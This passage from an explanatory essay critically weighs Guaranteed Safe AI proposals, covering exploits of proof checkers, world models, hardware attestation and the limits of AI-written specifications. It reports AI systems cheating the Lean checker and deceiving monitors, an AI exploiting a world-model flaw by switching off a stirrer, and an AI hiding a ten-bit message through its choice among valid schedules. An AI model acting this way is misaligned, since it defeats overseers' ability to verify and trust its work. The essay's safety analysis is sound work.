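Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Lean, agrees that AI models will find more bugs and that some will cheat, but he thinks experts would notice the cheating. Most exploits need unusual code, which reviewers know how to look for. Reviewers can also examine the exported proof, which can't run code, in many ways, and a proof built to fool the kernel will probably look odd in at least one of them. The false Collatz disproof, for example, contained a definition that Lean rejected when someone wrote it as ordinary source code. Thomas worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, because AI models can easily produce 100 million lines.

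Thomas's reasons seem strong for a proof that experts already suspect. But a company that checks thousands of proofs about its software each day can't ask two experts to examine each one. It could still automate some of Thomas's methods, such as writing out every definition as source code and looking for errors. That would make b smaller even when nobody already suspects the proof.

Both of them want developers to be careful about training models on Lean. Besides getting false theorems accepted, a model that had learned to get past the checker and any system monitoring its behaviour would probably be good at deceiving people.

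### Can a world model be good enough?

The critic Andrew Dickson thinks the proposal fails at premise 2, however good the proofs are. A proof applies to a set of rules and symbols, and Dickson knows of no engineered system with a proof about how it will behave in the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to verify the design of a computer that helped NASA's Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain design errors but could not show that the landing would succeed or that every transistor would work. According to an analysis he cites, software causes about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission, so flawless software would leave the other 80%.

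Dickson's main example is the DNA synthesis machine that Tegmark and Omohundro want, which would refuse to make anything without a proof that the product is safe for people. Dickson thinks the only precise way to predict what a new virus does to a person would be to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a cell much simpler than a human one, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Someone would also have to measure the body's starting state, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

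Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because developers then have to convince people that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be correct without being exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, which allows everything the real system can do and usually some things it can't. Suppose we know that the liquid in the tank never warms by more than 2 °C a minute, and that the heater stops heating within three minutes of the program turning it off. If the program turns the heater off when the liquid is at 70 °C, the liquid can't get hotter than 76 °C. This proof doesn't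 need the exact starting temperature or a simulation of the liquid's molecules.

The safety claim still depends on the figure of 2 °C a minute being right. If someone fills the tank with a different liquid that warms by 4 °C a minute, the temperature could reach 82 °C. The post therefore recommends a monitor that compares the real system with the model and switches to a safer mode if they disagree. A monitor that noticed the faster heating at 60 °C could turn off the heater immediately, and the liquid would get no hotter than 72 °C. But if the heating speeds up only at 70 °C, the monitor can't help, because the program is already turning the heater off.

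The guarantee here depends on the world model, and the monitor checks whether that model still applies. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* approves of monitors but says they would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which would be true if the guarantee were unconditional. The commenter also thinks it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, and this criticism is harder to answer. A sound but useless one is easy to make, such as a model in which the tank can reach any temperature at any moment.

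The virus example shows both the strength and the weakness of the reply. According to the post, we could guarantee that a virus can't infect people without simulating a body, by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair would let the virus into a cell. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but a safety check can be stricter than necessary. The calculation is far smaller than Dickson's, though the whole plan is still beyond current abilities, according to the post. It also proves something narrower than safety. Dickson points out that someone could use a gene-editing tool to insert harmful DNA directly into a cell, and that DNA might pass the test. The easier world model has weakened the specification, so some of the risk has moved from premise 2 to premise 1.

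Human behaviour is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could allow for a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier should show that the system is safe for all of them. Another commenter on the post asked how anyone could make a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If the set includes everything a person might do after reading a message, the system may be unable to send any message. The post concedes much of this. It calls the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do, and recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

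Critics and defenders also disagree about what the proposal promises. Dickson says that its supporters hope for proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach relies on quantifiable limits and that the specification itself can include probabilities. That reply fairly describes Dalrymple and colleagues' paper. Dickson's reading better fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who called their plan the only hope for a guaranteed solution.

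Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is only partly convincing, because the system's predictions might be part of a neural network that nobody can inspect. An attacker also needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do.

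Their strongest reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model those assumptions are at least written down. An engineer can then see the figure of 2 °C a minute, measure the real rate and correct the model. Hatfield-Dodds's alternative, listing what could go wrong, requires much of the same knowledge. Still, a written assumption is useful only if somebody has a way to test it. An engineer can check the tank's rate with a thermometer in an afternoon, but nobody has a comparable test for a model of how society will react to a new technology.

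### Is this the machine that the proof describes?

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to confirm premise 6. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesis machine could know that its circuits match the ones in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden back doors. The problem is worse for an AI service on the internet, because the customer never sees the machine. Dickson expects any guarantee to require continual physical inspections, which AI companies may refuse.

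Defenders of the approach suggest that a secure chip in the machine could hold a secret key and use it to sign a description of the program the machine is running. The customer would check the signature and compare the description with the one in the proof. This guards against a company secretly running a different program, but the customer then has to trust the chip and its makers. Tegmark and Omohundro want such chips to erase their keys when someone tampers with them, and they list provable tamper detection among the problems still to solve.

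### How much can an AI system be allowed to write?

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* warns against leaving the world model entirely to AI. An AI system can still help with both. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticize them and find cases where two versions differ, as long as people can examine the result. If an untrusted system wrote the specification, the world model and the proof without review, even a perfect checker would confirm only that the system's work was consistent.

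People also need to be careful when they write these parts themselves, because an AI system can exploit mistakes in a world model just as it can exploit bugs in a checker. Suppose the model of the tank treats the thermometer's reading as the temperature of all the liquid, which is roughly true while a stirrer is running. A program that turned off the stirrer to save power could let part of the liquid get much hotter than 80 °C while the thermometer stayed below it. The proof that the program meets its specification in the model would still be valid.

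Someone who designed the program by hand would probably leave the stirrer on. An AI system that tries millions of programs, and keeps whichever uses the least power and still has a proof, is much more likely to turn it off. Dalrymple and colleagues make this point about specifications by citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The 5% for the world model in the earlier table is therefore no more fixed than the 0.1% for the checker. Other checkers can recheck the proof within minutes, but someone has to measure the liquid to find the mistake about the stirrer.

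An AI system can also do harm through its choice among correct answers. Suppose people ask for a delivery schedule and 1,024 schedules meet the specification. The system can send a hidden ten-bit message by choosing one of them, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. If that requirement is too strict, people could instead limit how many answers the system may choose from.

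Proofs leave much more room for such choices, because one theorem can have an enormous number of proofs. This would matter more if people or other AI systems studied the proofs or reused parts of them, as they do in a shared library, than if only a checker read them.

Ammann's plan lists how far to trust AI systems among its open questions. It assumes that AI agents can do a lot of the formal work without anyone trusting them blindly, but says the benefit depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. An unreliable prover mostly wastes computing time, because the checker rejects its mistakes. But if an unreliable assistant helps people write the specification, it can leave out a danger, and the checker can't detect the omission.
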